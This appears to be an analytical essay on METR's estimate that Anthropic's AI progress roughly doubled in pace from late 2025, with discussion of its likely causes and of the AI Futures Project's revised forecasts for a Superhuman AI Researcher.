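The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it couldn't publish, is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

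The 95% interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

METR's estimate is higher than the factor of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR says this is because its estimate includes newer models. The Indian Express lists three of these, all unreleased, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. To place them on the same timeline as released models, METR dated each one from when most Anthropic employees could start using it. Because the record is so short, inconsistent dates could distort the trend. If the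 last model in a year of growth were dated two months too early, the slope would look 20% too steep.

Without the unreleased models, the data could also fit a single jump. Anthropic's earlier trend, fitted through Claude Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it, but Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez describes a reply by the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that, he gets a speed-up factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.9.

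A rough calculation shows why a year of data can't settle this. The table starts in October 2025 and uses Anthropic's 13.6 points a year as the old rate.

| Path | Points gained by October 2026 | Points gained by October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 14 | 27 |
| Jump of 5.8 points, then the old rate | 19 | 33 |
| Jump of 5.8 points and 1.4 times the old rate | 25 | 44 |
| 1.9 times the old rate, no jump | 26 | 52 |

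The newest models help rule out a jump followed by a return to the old rate, which would leave Anthropic about six points behind METR's estimate by October 2026. This fits Brinsa's account that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. But the newest models hardly distinguish Ord's reading from METR's, since the two readings differ by only one point so far, though they will be eight points apart a year later.

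Anthropic may also have been catching up. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to a factor of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A company that starts behind can grow faster than the leaders until it reaches them, for example by adopting proven methods. For catching up to explain the whole factor of 1.9 in one year, though, Anthropic would have had to close a gap of about 12 points, or almost eleven months of progress at its old rate. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it.

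There is good evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, but it is much less certain that the pace doubled. The evidence comes mainly from one company's models and from tasks with gradable answers, whereas Epoch AI found the 2024 break on three of four measures. METR also notes that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

### What caused it?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. It thinks other causes probably played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew later.

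METR confidently ruled out faster scaling of training compute. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but compute can explain a speed-up only if it starts to grow faster. If it grows fourfold every year and each fourfold increase adds the same number of points, the yearly gain from compute stays constant. METR had training compute figures for many parts of model development, the kind of data needed to check this, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The finding is compatible with Ord's argument about Mythos, because compute can grow at an unchanged average rate and still reach the released models in one large step.

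Other inputs are harder to rule out. A company that hires faster and runs more experiments can speed up without any help from AI, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. As with compute, staff would have to grow faster than before to explain the speed-up. Suppose progress depended only on the number of researchers, each percentage increase in staff brought the same gain, and staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. Doubling the pace would then require staff to grow 1.6²-fold, or about 2.6-fold, a year. Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. That is true of a single round of hiring, but the speed-up could last if staff kept growing at the faster rate.

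The timing suggests that AI helped, since Claude became able to program for hours on its own at about the time the slope changed. This evidence is weaker if METR is right that other causes played a large role at the start. The interviews are more specific, with one researcher telling METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.

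In informal Slack polls, staff also reported that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive in October. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, and an individual's productivity is also different from AI-attributable acceleration. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other half to waiting for training runs. The project then takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or 54%, of its former time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. An honest report of twelvefold productivity could therefore fit METR's estimate.

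Other measures of individual productivity have similar problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code is of the same quality and no wordier than before, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. That month, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey that provided little information about the overall level of risk.

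The 80% figure therefore depends heavily on judgement. Anthropic's own researchers did not agree on AI's share, and some of the evidence METR used to compare the explanations is not public.

### Will it last?

Each explanation implies a different forecast. A jump from one large training run doesn't repeat until the next such run, and catching up ends when the company reaches the frontier. Faster hiring can last for a while, but not indefinitely. Help from AI could grow, because better models do more of the research that produces their successors.

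Between the end of October 2026 and the end of 2027, Anthropic would make 14 months of progress at its old rate. At 1.4 times that rate it would make 20 months, and at 1.9 times, 27. If the factor started at 1.9 and doubled each year, it would make about 41. METR's data measure the rate so far, but the 41-month figure requires an assumption about how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

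METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, although it isn't confident about that. It also found that AI still helped mostly by assisting people, since it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Staff described early signs that it might soon be able to.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar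 work by the end of 2027.

They estimate from METR's report that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI's factor is 1 + 0.72, or 1.72. The table applies the same formula to other estimates.

| Overall speed-up | AI's factor if it caused half | AI's factor if it caused 80% |
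|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Ryan Greenblatt, who had overestimated progress in 2025, expected AI to speed up research only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to the blogger thezvi. That range would be about right if Ord's overall figure of 1.4 is correct, but clearly too low if METR's 1.9 is.

Such a large effect was also unlikely under the AI Futures model. The most aggressive distribution from August, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

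Lifland and colleagues updated the model without changing its structure or its input ranges. Each simulation draws a set of inputs and produces a path for AI's effect on research. They discarded the paths that did not match METR's estimate for November. The remaining paths reached a Superhuman AI Researcher at a median date of February 2027. This is a form of Bayesian updating, because inputs that often produce a match account for a larger share of the remaining paths than of the original ones.

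Their simpler methods mostly give later dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Software research uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth of self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

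The filtered model gives an earlier date than the research taste line for two reasons. In most paths that reach 1.7 by November, AI already has unusually good research taste, typically equal to a median human researcher's. The model also includes feedback, so further automation speeds up progress even more, whereas the straight line continues at the recent rate.

Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, that AI was already speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. This made the forecast later, because most paths that matched only the November value had grown faster than the May figure allows. A simple calculation separate from their model shows the effect, assuming that the part of the speed-up above one grows exponentially. If that part rises from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubles every 3.3 months, and a tenfold speed-up arrives about a year after November. If it starts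 from 0.05 in May instead, it doubles every 1.6 months, and the tenfold speed-up arrives about six months after November.

The methods in these rows are not fully independent. The research taste line is a simplified version of the full model, and two other methods use the same chart of self-reported uplift. The forecasters warn that self-reports may be too optimistic, and that an exponential may be too cautious because it leaves out feedback from automation. They published quickly and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, but thought any errors very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

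### How much should one estimate move a forecast?

When a result falls in the top 4% of a model's predictions, the inputs, the model's structure or the measurement may be wrong. Filtering accounts only for wrong inputs. It treats 1.7 as the correct value and selects paths that produce it, even if the model reaches that value by the wrong mechanism. Lifland and colleagues did look for errors in the structure, but reached no strong conclusions about why the model had failed.

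To account for measurement error, suppose there are only two possibilities. In one, Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI's factor is about 1.7. In the other, its progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely METR's report would be if progress had doubled than if it had not. Treating METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a band of measurement error on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate of about 2.4 if the range is an 80% interval and 7.7 if it is a 95% interval. The last row of the table assumes much more reliable evidence.

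| Likelihood ratio | Probability of doubled progress, starting from 4% | Starting from 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 9% | 30% |
| 7.7 | 24% | 58% |
| 20 | 45% | 78% |

Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is 85% if progress has doubled and 25% if it has not. If the initial probability of a doubling is 4%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7.7 raises it to 24%, and the combined chance is 0.24 × 85% + 0.76 × 25%, or 39%. If the initial probability is 15%, the combined chance is 60%. Expecting it to arrive in 2027 therefore requires either stronger evidence or a higher initial probability than the model's.

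There are reasons to accept both. The 4% came from the model, and a forecaster who knew that the model might be wrong could reasonably have started higher. METR's range may also understate its evidence. METR had expected diminishing returns, so a clear acceleration would have surprised it, and the range it gives after seeing the data probably already includes some of that scepticism. Combining that range with another sceptical prior would count the doubt twice. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whose reply Rodriguez reports, adds that benchmark scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left public, not the main reason for its conclusion. But METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge how strong it is.

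METR's report also overlaps with earlier evidence, since its estimate of 1.9 builds partly on the same scores. As thezvi points out, Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's. Anyone who had already taken that estimate and the later 1.7 into account should have changed their forecasts less in November. METR did add results from newer models and an outside review of the data.

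The data come from one company, but this is less of a problem for forecasting when the first Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. If Anthropic has sped up and is close to the frontier, that may happen sooner even if no other company has sped up. A forecast for the whole industry would need evidence from other companies.

A forecaster should therefore move the date substantially earlier, but not all the way to February 2027. The straight-line methods seem the better guide for now because they depend less on how much automation speeds up further progress. Any error in the recent rate would still carry over into their forecasts.

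### Replies and later evidence

Many people changed their earlier forecasts substantially. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, from thezvi, quotes Lifland as moving his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

Greenblatt said his earlier view was seriously wrong and now thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

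Anthropic's position has also changed. The company has a threshold at two years of progress in one year, and in its public risk report in August it estimated that the speed-up was below that. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

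Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed its line, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. This supports METR's estimate, since Anthropic can see all the redacted evidence, but it is not an independent measurement. McCandlish has promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing. The February 2027 median can be checked sooner than most forecasts of this kind, but a later arrival would not refute it, because the model gives even odds of one.
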